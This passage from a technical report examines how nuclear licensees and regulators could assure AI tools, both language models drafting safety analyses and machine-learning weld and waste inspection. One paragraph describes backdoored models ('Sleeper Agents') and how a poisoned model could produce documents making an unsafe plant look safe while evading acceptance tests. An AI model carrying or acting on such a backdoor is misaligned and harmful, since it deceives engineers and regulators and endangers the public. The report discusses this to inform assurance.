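| Model maker | Training data, how it filtered them, tests that went badly | Most of this, for commercial and legal reasons |
| Cloud host | The exact version in use, and the hardware and software that run it | Changes that the host considers too small to announce |
| Tool developer | Built-in instructions, search settings, its own test results | Instructions and failed tests that it treats as trade secrets |

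Under a confidentiality agreement, the licensee can see the tool developer's instructions and failed tests, but not training data details that the model maker never shared with the developer. Neither company knows the licensee's plant, so even full disclosure would not amount to a safety case.

Evidence about a supplier's model can also go out of date when the supplier replaces the model. Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues (2026) report INL's tests of the Microsoft tool in *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis*. They finished the report on 27 February, about a month before Microsoft's government cloud was due to withdraw GPT-4o, the model they tested, on 31 March. They expect its replacement, GPT-5.1, to do better. That is likely, but a licensee would need new tests before relying on GPT-5.1 in a safety case.

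A supplier's model could also contain a backdoor. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), researchers trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. In *Fission for Algorithms*, a report for the AI Now Institute, Guerra and Khlaaf (2025) warn that an attacker could use a poisoned model to produce documents that make an unsafe plant look safe. Acceptance tests would probably miss the backdoor. If its trigger occurs in one prompt in a million, 4,600 randomly chosen test prompts have less than a 0.5% chance of including it.

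An auditor could inspect a small model's training data and repeat the training, but buyers of commercial language models rarely have the data or the code. Guerra and Khlaaf give no case of a backdoor being used to corrupt a licensing document, and the false text would still have to get past engineers and inspectors. Ordinary errors are a more immediate problem, though the licensee can't rule out a backdoor by testing.

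### The intelligent customer

ONR expects a licensee to be an "intelligent customer", meaning it knows what it needs from a supplier, can specify and supervise the work, and can judge the result. For a language model, the licensee needs staff who know what the tool can get wrong and what that could lead to. It doesn't have to be able to train the model, just as it doesn't have to be able to forge a pressure vessel.

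INL's experience suggests that this is harder than it sounds. The project team had little documentation on how to configure the tool, and wrote the instructions for each section without the nuclear safety analysts who would later review the draft. The analysts found long descriptions of equipment in sections meant as overviews, while important facts about the facility were missing. Sinha Roy and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the instructions, so a better model alone would not have fixed it.

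A licensee can protect itself to some extent in the contract. It could ask for:

- notice of any change to the model, and time to rerun its acceptance tests before the new version goes live
- the tool's built-in instructions and search settings, under a confidentiality agreement
- a list of known failures, including those that other customers report
- the right to show this material to the regulator.

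A tool developer can agree to most of this only if its contract with the model maker allows it, so the licensee should also ask to see the relevant terms of that contract.

### Commercial-grade dedication

Nuclear plants have long bought parts from companies that don't follow nuclear quality rules, since a manufacturer may see little point in running a special quality programme for a few customers. In the United States, a licensee can accept such a part for safety use through a process called commercial-grade dedication. The licensee first lists the part's critical characteristics, the properties it must verify to have reasonable assurance that the part will perform its safety function. For a relay, these might include the voltage at which it switches and whether it still works during an earthquake. The licensee, or a specialist company acting for it, then verifies each characteristic by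 one or more of four methods.

| Method | For a relay | For a large language model |
|---|---|---|
| Test the item | Test a sample from each batch | All copies of a file are identical, so one set of tests covers them all. No set of prompts covers everything that users may ask for. |
| Survey the supplier's quality controls | Auditors visit the factory | The model maker has little reason to open its records to one utility. |
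| Witness the manufacture | An inspector watches the important steps | Training is over before the licensee buys. An inspector can still watch the tool developer's tests. |
| Review past performance | Years of records for the same type of relay | Each new version starts a new record. |

Some of these obstacles are commercial. US nuclear operators already share audits of their suppliers, and a model maker might open its records to a joint audit team even if it would refuse a single utility. The lack of a performance record is harder to overcome. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, could have had a record of at most 22 months by its planned withdrawal from the government cloud.

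Dedication is more promising for a narrow function. Many drafting tools use a second, smaller model to search the licensee's documents. A licensee could download an open search model, freeze its weights, and require it to put the right passage among the first ten results for at least 99% of questions. If the model did this for about 460 representative questions without a miss, the formula for failure-free tests would give 99% confidence that it meets the requirement. A licensee can also test a pre-trained image model against a stated requirement once a developer has adapted it to one task, but nobody can write a comparable list of critical characteristics for producing a correct safety analysis.

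A drafting tool may not need dedication. Under NQA-1, the main American standard for nuclear quality assurance, engineers can use a computer program in a design analysis if someone has verified the program beforehand, or if they verify its results each time they use it. The rule was meant for calculation programs, but companies that promise expert review of every AI draft are in effect choosing the second option. This avoids having to examine the inside of the model and makes the safety case depend on the people who check the text.

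### What model makers disclose

The EU's AI Act requires makers of general-purpose models released since August 2025 to publish a summary of their training data. Makers of older models have until August 2027. The European Commission's template for this summary is meant mainly to help people such as copyright holders exercise their rights. Makers report the amount of data only in broad bands, one of which runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens of text. They must name the large public data sets they used and list the top 10% of web domains by the amount of content collected, but they don't have to list individual documents.

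The Act also requires model makers to give technical information, including the type and provenance of the training data, to companies that build on their models. Trade secrets remain protected. Model makers owe this duty to the tool developer, so a licensee that buys a finished tool still has to obtain the information through its contract.

The *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in the December 2025 edition, but that edition had new questions and new companies, so the averages are not strictly comparable. Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. Scores ranged from 14 for xAI and Midjourney to 95 for IBM, so a licensee that needs to know about the data has some choice of supplier.

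An assessor with the EU summary would still not know whether the test documents were also training data. NRC publishes many licence applications, so a drafting tool may reproduce a published safety report well because its model memorised it. If the summary listed NRC's website as a source, that would make memorisation more plausible but would not prove it. The safest test material is therefore unpublished plant documents. The assessor would also lack results on nuclear documents and a list of differences between versions.

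### How drafting tools find and cite sources

Demand for these tools comes from the cost and length of licensing. Dave (2026), in *AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews*, contrasts the $500 million and seven years that the reactor developer NuScale needed around 2020 with a target of $10 million and the 18 months that a presidential order now allows.

Several companies sell or are developing tools for this work. Westinghouse trained a model called bertha on its own nuclear data. Atomic Canyon first helped owners of existing reactors with regulatory compliance and then began working with a national laboratory on licensing new ones, according to Axios' *AI-nuclear partnership aims to streamline licensing* (2025). Nuclearn spoke about AI for licensing documents and section 50.59 decisions at a September 2025 meeting listed in NRC's *Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Regulatory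 Applications Workshops*. These descriptions contain no error rates, so the tests by US government laboratories are more informative.

The tools in those tests use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the language model is supposed to take its facts from documents that the user supplies:

1. Software divides the documents into passages. INL's standard setting for Microsoft's tool was 1,200 tokens per passage, with 180 tokens of overlap so that a sentence at the boundary keeps its context.
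2. An embedding model turns each passage into a list of numbers. Passages with similar meanings get similar numbers.
3. For each section of the draft, the software finds the passages whose numbers are closest to those of the request.
4. The language model receives these passages and writes the section, citing its sources.

Searching by meaning can miss exact terms such as the number of a regulation. *From Data to Evidence*, by Mandelli, Wang and O'Rear, describes another INL tool that searches by both meaning and keyword, then combines the two rankings. A passage at rank r scores 1/(61 + r) in the search by meaning and 1.5/(61 + r) in the keyword search. A passage that comes tenth in both scores a total of 2.5/71, or 0.035, while one that comes first by keyword but is missing from the other list scores 1.5/62, or 0.024. Passages that both searches find therefore tend to rank higher.

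Their tool also requires the model to cite a passage for every fact and to insert a marker wherever the documents don't cover a required topic. The tool then compares each sentence with the retrieved passages and flags any sentence that resembles none of them. It also looks for quantities whose values differ between sections.

The search settings can change the draft as much as the instructions do. Sinha Roy and colleagues varied five settings one at a time. When they accepted passages with only 20% relevance, the draft included plausible features, such as decontamination facilities, with no clear basis in the documents. When they required 100%, it left out real details such as the wind and snow loads. They mostly produced one draft per setting, so some of these differences may be due to chance. A licensee should still put the settings under configuration control along with the model.

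### What the tests found

Three American tests have published results:

| Test | Draft | Time | Errors reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sinha Roy and colleagues, Microsoft's tool | One chapter for a hypothetical reactor | Experts estimated a saving of about 50% | Wrong values and systems from other reactor types, with no total |
| Mandelli and colleagues, INL's own tool | 47 sections for a real research reactor | About 90 minutes | Four critical factual errors, and six unsupported claims about systems that the reactor lacks |
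| US Department of Energy, Everstar's tool | 208 pages for a hypothetical reactor | One day, against four to six weeks for a team | Confusion between safety limits and operating ranges, with no total |

In the first test, the design documents limited leakage from the containment building to 5,500 cubic centimetres per second at a stated pressure. The draft gave 10,500, which appears in none of the sources. Reviewers also found a reactor power of 600 megawatts in the draft, although the test facility can only hold reactors of up to 20 megawatts. One reviewer suspected that the model was generalising from other gas-cooled reactors. If so, retrieval had not stopped the training data from affecting the draft.

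Sinha Roy and colleagues also gave the instructions for one section to two newer chatbots and scored the results from one to five on four criteria. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 5, ChatGPT with GPT-5.2 averaged 3.3 and Microsoft's tool averaged 2.5. Stronger models have come out since GPT-4o, so its errors are a poor guide to what a new tool would do. But the comparison covered a single section, and the scoring hides a serious omission. ChatGPT's text contained no errors and received full marks for factual correctness, but it left out the reactor protection system, which is an important safety system.

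The estimate that the tool halves the work comes from experts who read the draft. Nobody timed one team writing a chapter with the tool and another writing the same chapter without it. Sinha Roy and colleagues acknowledge that no objective standard exists for judging AI-written nuclear documents, and that they had no approved chapter in the same format for comparison.

In the second test, one section described the research reactor's fuel as highly enriched uranium, when it is low-enriched. The search had found general NRC guidance for other kinds of reactor, and the model relied on it. A citation is therefore not enough, because an error like this can cite a real document that doesn't apply. Comparing sentences with passages may not catch the error either, because "highly enriched" and "low-enriched" occur in very similar sentences.

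Mandelli and colleagues changed the search instructions and limits for nine sections, redrafted them, and report that no unsupported claims remained. By then they knew what had gone wrong, but on another reactor someone would first have to find the errors. The 201 markers for missing information, in 28 of the 47 sections, may be the more useful result. They gave the team a list of documents to look for, whereas a human author might not have mentioned the gaps.

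The Department of Energy (2026) describes the output of Everstar's tool, Gordian, as "computed and verified, not inferred". A spokesperson was more cautious in Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026), saying the tool still needed work on distinguishing safety limits from operating ranges. A plant that normally runs at 300–350°C might have a safety limit of 500°C, and a document that confused the two could appear to permit routine operation at 480°C. An expert compared the draft to a "Revision 0", or first version. The one day in the table covers generating the document, but not the expert's review or any corrections.

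### What regulators have accepted

None of these tests amounts to regulatory acceptance. Two concerned hypothetical reactors. The third was part of preparing a real safety report for Idaho State University's research reactor, but Mandelli and colleagues do not report that the NRC has reviewed the text. In April 2026, the Department of Energy's team was still seeking a formal NRC working group on AI-assisted licensing.

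In 2024, the NRC reviewed its regulations and more than 500 guides and found them generally sufficient for AI, though some areas needed clarification. The review did not approve any AI tool. The agency's account of its AI work, updated in November 2026, includes no approval of drafting software. Some applications may still contain AI-drafted text, since an engineer who adopts a paragraph and signs for it may not disclose how it was written.

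NRC also uses AI for its own reviews, and an NRC official said in June 2026 that it was shortening them (Graham, 2026, *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*). NRC has an AI assistant that helps staff search past documents when a licensee asks to raise a reactor's power, a review that covers about 120 technical areas. If the applicant and the regulator use similar models, both may overlook the same omission. NRC's reviewers would then need a way to find gaps without such a model.

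Britain has no settled guidance on the subject either. In an industry strategy, the Nuclear Institute proposes guidance on using generative AI for technical documents and safety cases, and a joint working group with the regulator to improve that guidance.

### Drafting and understanding

Guerra and Khlaaf object to this use of AI even if the drafts improve. They argue that a licence application is a means of ensuring that the people responsible for a nuclear plant understand and control its risks. Engineers gain that understanding by working out what can go wrong, comparing designs and explaining why the chosen one is safe, and the documents record the result. If a model writes the documents, the licensee may not have done that reasoning.

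In INL's test, a team without nuclear safety specialists produced the draft, which Sinha Roy and colleagues count in the tool's favour. Guerra and Khlaaf would see this as the danger. They make a similar complaint about a Microsoft proposal in which a user asks a model to describe a picture from a nuclear plant's application. They argue that someone who needed to ask would not be qualified to work on the application.

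They also argue, less convincingly, that the models are inaccurate. They cite a test in which GPT-4o and a Claude model answered fewer than half of the factual questions correctly, but that test measured what older models could recall, whereas a drafting tool supplies the model with the documents. They cite another study in which AI made experienced programmers 19% slower, but it tested tools from early 2025 on a different kind of work. Their most relevant evidence is a 2025 NASA review by Graydon and Lehman. It found no studies that compared the cost of different ways of producing safety arguments or measured how automation affects the people who supervise it, and INL's tests did not examine either question.

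The strength of the objection about understanding depends on when the drafting takes place, not on the error rate. In Everstar's test, experts had already written a safety analysis for the Department of Energy, and the tool converted it into the form that the NRC uses. Little understanding is lost if the same experts then check the result. A tool that proposes the hazards or selects the safety systems the plant needs takes over the work engineers learn from. The AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process* goes further, and its title makes no exception for this kind of conversion.

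Bloomfield (2026) has worked on software that assembles safety arguments by formal rules. In *Understanding*, he thinks automation could reduce errors and help engineers explore alternatives, but he wants developers to measure whether it improves or weakens people's understanding, as well as how quickly it produces documents. He borrows the term "epistemic debt" from research on AI-assisted programming, where a team's software can grow faster than the team's understanding of it. The debt is hard to notice because people tend to think they understand a complicated system until they have to explain it step by step.

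Bloomfield proposes two documents. An "Understanding Basis" would argue that the people involved understand enough to make a particular decision. A "Personal Understanding Statement" would set out what one person involved understands, what doubts remain and why that is sufficient. Both ideas are at an early stage, and he has not yet tested them. One obvious risk is that staff would ask a language model to write the statements. He suggests several practical tests that would be harder to delegate, such as giving reviewers plausible but flawed drafts, or asking them to defend the argument without the tool.

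### What it takes to check every output

The Department of Energy answers such criticism with the principle that "experts design, AI accelerates, and experts validate". This division of work is reasonable and matches the option in NQA-1 of verifying results each time. It also assumes that experts check the results well, which needs evidence like any other claim in a safety case.

The time needed to check a draft is the easiest part to estimate. Suppose that a 208-page draft contains ten factual statements a page and that an engineer takes three minutes to open each source and compare it. Checking all 2,080 statements would take 104 hours, or about two and a half weeks for one person. If the Department of Energy is right that writing the document without AI takes four to six weeks, even a team of two would spend eight to twelve person-weeks on it. Guerra and Khlaaf expect that careful review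 would probably take longer than writing without AI. On these figures, comparing statements with sources would take less time, although repeating the reasoning might take more.

Checking a sample is quicker but gives much weaker evidence. If an engineer checks 100 randomly chosen statements and finds no errors, they can be 95% confident only that no more than about 3% of all the statements are wrong. In a document of about 2,000 statements, that allows up to 60 errors, and one of them could be in the containment leak rate.

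Comparing statements with their sources also leaves out three kinds of error that the tests produced or made likely:

- The source may not apply. The reviewer has to confirm that it describes this reactor, and that no later amendment has replaced it.
- Something may be missing. A reviewer who works through the draft from start to finish may not notice that it never mentions the protection system. Someone should start from the list of required topics and the design documents, and look for each item in the draft.
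- Each statement may be correct and the argument still unsound. An engineer has to decide whether the facts support the conclusion, which requires much the same reasoning as writing the argument.

A second language model can help with the first two. Mandelli and colleagues offer this as an option, and the Department of Energy plans an AI reviewer for Gordian. The second model may make the same mistakes as the first, particularly if both receive the same passages. The licensee should therefore count it as a safeguard only against the kinds of errors that tests show it finds.

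A trial with planted errors would also measure how well human reviewers check. INL's results suggest which errors to plant: a doubled leak rate, a cooling system from another type of reactor, a safety limit in place of an operating range, and a missing protection system. The licensee should report the results for each kind of error separately, because reviewers may find most of the wrong numbers but few of the omissions.

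To test whether the tool saves time, the licensee could have similar teams prepare the same chapter with and without it, counting the hours spent on checking and correction. The licensee could then plant the same number of errors in both finished chapters and see which team finds more. This would show whether people are better at finding errors in a document they wrote themselves, as Guerra and Khlaaf's argument implies.

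NRC's questions are a further test of whether engineers understand the safety case. Dave's analysis of more than 1,200 documents from advanced reactor applications found that NRC and applicants deal with each other mainly by exchanging information, through written requests, audits and requests to confirm facts. Before submitting an application, the licensee could hold a practice session in which colleagues question the engineers who will sign it, asking, for example, why the leak limit is 5,500 and what would happen at 10,500. An engineer who can answer only by going back to the tool does not yet understand that part of the safety case, even if the text is correct.

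## Weld inspection and waste sorting: AI tools in nuclear trials and qualification

A tool that looks for cracks is easier to check than one that drafts licensing documents, because engineers can make a piece of metal with known cracks and count how many the tool finds. The nuclear industry already tests human inspectors this way and has begun to test AI tools too.

### Qualifying an inspection

Non-destructive testing means looking for flaws in a part without damaging it, usually with ultrasound or X-rays. Qualification is a formal demonstration that the equipment, procedure and people are fit for a particular inspection. The European Network for Inspection and Qualification (ENIQ) publishes a common method, the *European Methodology for Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing* (2026), which each country adapts to its own rules. The method combines a technical justification with other elements,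 such as practical trials.

The technical justification is a written argument, based on physics, modelling and earlier results, that the technique can find the flaws that matter. The practical trials use test blocks, which are copies of the component containing flaws of known size and position. In an open trial, the inspection team knows about the flaws and checks that the procedure works. In a blind trial, inspectors must find the flaws without that information. ENIQ's *Qualification Levels and Approaches* (2025) allows the amount of qualification work to vary with the importance of the inspection.

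Test blocks are expensive, so a trial may include only a few flaws. An inspector who finds ten out of ten has shown, at 95% confidence, only that their detection rate is at least about 74%. Showing a rate of at least 90% requires finding 29 out of 29. Trials therefore concentrate on the hardest flaws, and the technical justification has to cover the rest. According to *A Bayesian Framework for the Quantitative Modelling of the ENIQ Methodology* (Gandossi and Simola, 2007), the usual outcome is a statement on whether there is high confidence that the inspection will perform as required for a given component and range of defects.

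### Reading a detection curve

A single detection rate can mislead because large cracks are easier to find than small ones. Engineers therefore plot the probability of detection against flaw size. Xia, Meeker and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Assisted Probability of Detection Studies for Image-Based Human Inspection*, give a common form of the curve:

POD(x) = Φ((x − μ) / σ).

Here x is the flaw size, μ is the size that inspectors find half the time, and σ measures how gradually detection improves with size. Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations. For an invented inspection with μ = 2 mm and σ = 0.8 mm, the curve gives:

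| Crack depth | (x − μ) / σ | Probability of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 mm | −1.25 | 11% |
| 2 mm | 0 | 50% |
| 3 mm | 1.25 | 89% |
| 4 mm | 2.5 | 99% |

The crack depth with a 90% chance of detection, called a90, is μ + 1.28σ = 2 + 1.28 × 0.8 = 3.02 mm. But μ and σ are estimates from a limited number of flaws, so standards often use a90/95, the upper 95% confidence bound on a90. Suppose that bound is 3.6 mm. If the plant needs to find 3.5 mm cracks with 90% probability at 95% confidence, this inspection fails, even though the best estimate of a90 is below 3.5 mm. A trial with more flaws might lower the bound enough to pass.

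Xia and colleagues produced X-ray images of a weld with 105 simulated cracks and had five inspectors each examine them twice. The 1,050 results provide much less evidence than results from 1,050 different cracks would, because most of the variation came from differences between the cracks. A tight crack can disappear from an X-ray if its angle to the beam changes by a few degrees.

Inspectors missed far more cracks when they could adjust the screen's greyscale themselves, so the researchers locked the settings and started again. A detection curve therefore applies to a person using a particular display and procedure.

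### ENIQ's guidance on machine learning

ENIQ's *Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing Systems that Make Use of Machine Learning* (2021) keeps this basic structure. The amount to qualify depends on what the model does:

| Role of the model | What needs qualification |
|---|---|
| It rechecks data that a person has already analysed | In principle nothing, but in practice the model's results may influence the person, so ENIQ concludes that it needs qualification |
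| It alerts a person who reviews all the data | The model, because its alerts influence the person |
| It selects the areas that a person reviews | Mainly its ability to detect and locate flaws, because nobody has to look at the other areas |
| It analyses the data alone | Everything, including identifying the type of flaw and measuring it |

The model must stay fixed during and after qualification. ENIQ mentions that a second copy could learn from new inspections while the approved copy remains in use, and then be qualified as the next version, but it gives no guidance on doing this. A 2021 guide from the standards body ASTM also covers only software whose parameters stay fixed.

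The technical justification relies more on experiments than usual. An engineer can explain from physics why a badly angled crack returns little sound, but not why a network misses a clear echo. The developer therefore has to describe the training data, which should include representative examples of flaws and of flaw-free metal. ENIQ uses "test" data to mean the data used to monitor training, which most machine-learning engineers call validation data. The final evaluation uses a separate "qualification" set.

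ENIQ recommends replacing the open and blind trials with a single blind one, since the model takes over much of the operator's role. The hardest flaws in that trial should include types rare in the training data as well as those physically difficult to detect. The organisers can add flaws below the required size to see how much margin the model has.

ENIQ also recommends monitoring false calls, where the model reports a flaw in sound metal. Most of the metal is sound, so a model that performs poorly on unfamiliar data has many more chances to make a false call than to miss a flaw. A rise in false calls could therefore be an early warning of poor performance.

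*Machine learning for NDT in the Finnish nuclear industry* reports that qualification bodies consulted for the paper thought the ENIQ framework was flexible enough for machine-learning systems.

### Detectors trained on real and virtual flaws

The main practical obstacle is the shortage of flaws to train on. Virkkunen, Koskinen and colleagues (2019), in *Augmented Ultrasonic Data for Machine Learning*, started with three real cracks, 1.6, 4.0 and 8.6 mm deep, in a stainless steel pipe weld. They extracted each crack's ultrasonic signal, scaled it down to imitate smaller cracks, and inserted it elsewhere in the scan, producing 20,000 images for training and validation. They also copied signals from unflawed metal to other parts of the scan, so that the network could not learn to detect the editing instead of the cracks.

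They then gave the network and three experienced inspectors the same 200 new images, 86 of which contained cracks. The network found all 86 cracks, the smallest of which was 0.9 mm, and made no false calls. The inspectors' a90 values were 2.7, 3.0 and 5.6 mm. The inspector with the worst value made only two false calls, while the one at 3.0 mm made 36, which suggests that some of the gap reflected differences in caution rather than skill. In an earlier test of eight other inspectors, however, those who made more false calls did not detect cracks any better.

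Virkkunen and colleagues describe the network's performance as superhuman, which is true for this set of images but is weak evidence about other cracks. All 86 images came from the three cracks used in training, and detecting three out of three shows a detection rate of only at least 37% at 95% confidence. If the images were independent, the network's perfect score would show a rate of at least 96.6%. The researchers acknowledge that three cracks are too few and do not expect the network to work as it stands on cracks in general.

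A later test, done for the US nuclear regulator, came closer to an independent check. In *Evaluation of Machine Learning Models for Automated Data Analysis*, Elen, Prowant and colleagues (2025) tested a commercial tool from Trueflaw, the Finnish company that supplied the virtual flaws in the 2019 study. The researchers scanned their own test blocks of welds between different metals, following the procedure used to collect the tool's training data. The tool found 92.5% of the flaws and missed three, which implies about 40 flaws. Only 44% of its indications were correct, which implies nearly 50 false calls.

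A newer version found every flaw but made more false calls, which Elen also reports in *Evaluation of Automated Data Analysis Systems for In-Service Inspections*. Neither account gives the new number of false calls, so it is unclear whether the model had improved or had only become more sensitive. An inspector can reject false calls, but rejecting too many would use up the time the tool is meant to save.

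The same project also trained a network on ultrasonic images of saw cuts in a steel plate and tested it on a pipe with real fatigue cracks. The network missed the flaw in all 128 images that contained one, but its accuracy was still 73% because it correctly classified the 352 images without flaws. Since it made no false calls, ENIQ's early warning would not have revealed the problem. On another pipe, a network trained on the same plate found the flaw in 262 of 270 images that contained one and made no false calls, so success on one specimen was a poor guide to performance on another.

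### The first qualified use

In June 2025 the Ringhals nuclear plant in Sweden used AI in a qualified ultrasonic inspection, which ASNT's *AI Takes On Key Role in Qualified Ultrasonic Testing* describes as the first such use. Trueflaw developed the tool with the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research organisation funded largely by utilities. The Swedish Qualification Centre qualified the tool to inspect the places where tubes pass through the reactor's lid.

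Each lid has 60 to 80 of these tubes, and reviewing the data for each tube takes about 90 minutes. EPRI Journal's *From Hours to Minutes* (2025) puts the total at the equivalent of four miles of data. In field trials the model flagged about 3% of the data. If review time fell in proportion, it would drop from 90–120 hours to about three or four. The real saving is probably smaller, because flagged areas need more attention than ordinary ones.

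The model took about five years to reach qualification. *Tekoäly tarkastuksissa* (Virkkunen, 2025) dates it to 2020. In 2021 the model found every flaw in a set of qualification data, and field trials in the United States followed in 2022 and 2023. The developers trained it on data from cancelled or decommissioned components and added virtual flaws.

Sweden kept both an open and a blind stage, instead of the single trial that ENIQ recommends. Ringhals had no suitable test blocks, so EPRI shipped some from the United States and the Swedish body approved them. In the blind stage, the model had to find every flaw before the human analysts could see any data. The analysts then reviewed the areas it had flagged, with access to the rest of the data, and all the analysts passed.

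This is real evidence, but EPRI Journal does not give the number of flaws in the blind stage, which determines how meaningful a perfect score is. It also does not report how the analysts would have done without the model.

During the first outage, the analysts did not trust the model and rechecked all the data. Within days they were confident that it was missing nothing, and in the second outage they relied on it from the start. Their recheck could reveal missed cracks only if the lid had cracks. If it had two or fewer, the recheck is weak evidence of how often the model would miss one, so the blind trial remains the better evidence.

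As of December 2025, this was EPRI's only AI inspection tool in full field use. The tools for other welds and for the core shroud, a steel cylinder around the reactor core, were still in development.

### The British trial of 2025–26

Britain's trial dealt with tools at an earlier stage. ONR led it from September 2025 to March 2026, and the Environment Agency and the regulators for workplace safety and for nuclear defence work took part. Four licensees supplied the examples: Rolls-Royce Submarines, NNB Generation Company (which is building Hinkley Point C), Sellafield Limited and Nuclear Restoration Services. The participants held workshops to discuss what evidence each tool would need, but they did not run the tools or test them independently.

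The trial covered two uses, weld radiographs and nuclear waste, and the waste use involved two different tools:

| Tool | Task | Performance | Check on the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weld radiographs | One model finds defects, and another decides which need action | Target: 90% probability of detection at 95% confidence | A radiographer reviews some of the results |
| Waste sludge | Software measures how falling drops deform, to estimate how runny the sludge is | Preliminary target: right on at least two of every three drops | An operator decides how full to make the storage container |
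| Waste sorting | A model identifies particular items by sight | Currently finds about 80% | A gamma detector measures the items that the model identifies |

The participants organised the discussion around a mock safety case with three claims: the requirements are sufficiently defined, the system meets them initially, and the system will meet them in future.

**The requirements are sufficiently defined.** The weld tool had the clearest requirement because its target is already the industry standard for inspection. The target still needs to be tied to specific defects, because a tool could find 90% of all defects that need action while missing most of the smallest. It also has to apply to the two models together. If each handles 90% of such defects correctly and their errors are independent, the pair handles only 81%, so each would need about 95% for the pair to reach 90%.

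ONR does not settle on one role for the radiographer. In one place, the radiographer reviews every film with a defect that needs action and periodically checks the cleared films. In another, the radiographer only samples the AI's decisions. The two arrangements need different safety cases because the second leaves some reported defects unreviewed, as well as some cleared films.

For waste sorting, the licensee wants to match the present manual process, which, ONR reports, has sent no items to the wrong category. The model currently misses about 200 of every 1,000 items. That could still be safe if missed items stay with the more radioactive waste, where a mistake costs money but does little harm. If they go to the less protected store, the gamma detector won't catch them, because it checks only items the model has picked out. The requirement therefore has to state where missed items go.

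**The system meets the requirements initially.** This claim had the largest gaps. ONR gives no test results for the weld tool. Its developers trained and tested the models only on images with defects. Such a test can measure how often the models recognise a defect, but not how often they would report one in a sound weld. The tool must distinguish defective welds from sound ones, so the developers also need images of sound welds, as ENIQ recommends.

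Defects are scarce because manufacturers make few bad welds. ONR advises developers to decide at the start whether data from other uses or synthetic data would be suitable. Meeting the target requires at least 29 independent defects if none are missed, or 46 if one is missed. Applying the target separately to pores, wormholes and lack of fusion would triple those numbers.

The sludge tool had no training data yet. The developers will probably build a rig that drops materials of known consistency. They also need to include a success rate in their target. If the software is right on 80% of drops and its errors are independent, it will be right on at least two drops in about 90% of sets of three. But an unusual sludge may cause the same error on all three drops, and then more drops would help very little.

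**The system will meet the requirements in future.** None of the tools had an operating record to support this claim, so the participants could only discuss plans. ONR considers monitoring even more important for AI than for other components. Inspection already has a procedure for some changes. ENIQ's *Maintenance of Inspection Qualifications* (2024) notes that changes to documents, equipment or software can require an updated qualification.

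Sampling the cleared radiographs would catch a badly failing tool but could easily miss a small decline. If the tool clears 10,000 radiographs and ten of them contain defects that need action, a radiographer who checks 500 at random has a 60% chance of seeing none of the ten. Inserting radiographs with known defects would be a more sensitive check. The licensee could also monitor false calls, but it would first need to know the normal rate, which it cannot get from the present test images.

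### What changed since the 2023 pilot

The three claims came from an earlier trial, for which Adelard wrote the mock safety case. ONR and the Environment Agency's *Regulators’ Pioneer Fund (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology)* reports on that trial, which considered AI that helps inspect important structures and AI that moves robot arms in a glovebox. For the robot, the main engineering change participants identified was a containment strong enough to withstand any force from the arms.

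The 2023 participants concluded that nobody could yet make a numerical claim about an AI component's reliability. Where its failure could have significant consequences, they advised assuming that it would fail every time. Under that assumption, the weld tool in the later trial would save no work, because a radiographer would have to examine every film for defects the model had missed.

By 2026 the participants were discussing a numerical target for the weld tool. The earlier advice was too broad for inspection, where engineers have a standard way to measure how often a person or a machine finds a flaw. The change does not prove that the advice was wrong, because ONR does not explain it and no developer has shown that the tool meets the target.

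Both groups preferred models that stay fixed after training, and the later trial selected only supervised models with a single task. ONR finds these easier to validate than generative AI with many uses, partly because a person can check a reported defect on a radiograph.

Staff competence seems to have improved little. In 2023, participants expected AI expertise to come at first from outside the nuclear industry. In 2026, ONR still said that the skills licensees need to judge a supplier's AI were limited in the sector. It wants people who understand both the model and the job, since a data scientist may not know which missed defect would cause a leak. It also warns that staff who rely on the tool may lose their own skills.

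ONR's main conclusion in 2026 was that it had identified "no fundamental reasons" why the proposed approaches would be incompatible with existing regulation. It had limited information and said the outcome for each tool would depend on its detailed design and use. The conclusion is not a formal regulatory position, and ONR did not approve any of the tools. A separate team would assess any real application.

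When ONR announced the report, it went further and said the project had shown that licensees could safely use AI for more purposes under the present rules. The workshops did not show this, because nobody tested whether any of the tools was safe. ONR plans to review progress with the licensees in early 2027.

### Why inspection tools are easier to assure

An inspection tool has several advantages over most other AI in a nuclear plant. It does one job, and it marks a place on a scan that a person can examine. The plant keeps the data, so a second team can analyse the same scan months later. No immediate action follows the tool's answer, whereas a robot arm could hit something within seconds. The tool's results can also be compared with those of human inspectors, which show how good the present inspection is.

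ONR's proposal for the trial, *Accelerating deployment of artificial intelligence in nuclear installations* (2025), suggested judging whether an AI tool is ready by four criteria: whether people understand its failures, whether independent safeguards exist, whether it has operating experience, and whether staff have clear roles. The Ringhals tool does fairly well on most of these. It is weakest on independent safeguards, because it has none against flaws that the model misses.

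The waste tools share some of these advantages, since each also does a single job with a fixed model. But they have no equivalent of ENIQ's trials, which have agreed test pieces and pass criteria. The planned sludge rig could serve as a kind of test block if the materials it drops behave like the waste in Britain's old storage ponds and silos.

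## Reusing the same evidence with different regulators

A developer whose inspection tool has passed a trial in one country will want to use the same evidence in another. How much of it the second regulator accepts depends on its own rules and on what the first regulator asked for.

Take an invented tool that looks for cracks in X-ray images of welds. A radiographer examines every image the tool marks, and nobody examines the rest. The developer has assembled this package:

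- a record of where the training images came from and who labelled them
- the final weights, their hash and everything needed to rerun the tool
- an operating envelope that gives the types of steel, the thicknesses and the X-ray equipment
- a blind trial in which the tool found 96 of 100 cracks and marked 60 of 2,000 images of sound welds
- a trial that measured how often radiographers dismissed a real crack the tool had marked
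- a procedure for retraining and retesting.

A score of 96 is the lowest that shows a detection rate of at least 90% with 95% confidence, which was the target in the British weld trial. Judging by each regime's rules and guidance, the likely responses are:

| Regime | Probably accepts | Probably adds | Probably rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK nuclear | The blind trial, as part of an inspection qualification | A safety case for the particular plant, with reasons for not adding more protection | A 90% claim for kinds of defect that the trial left out |
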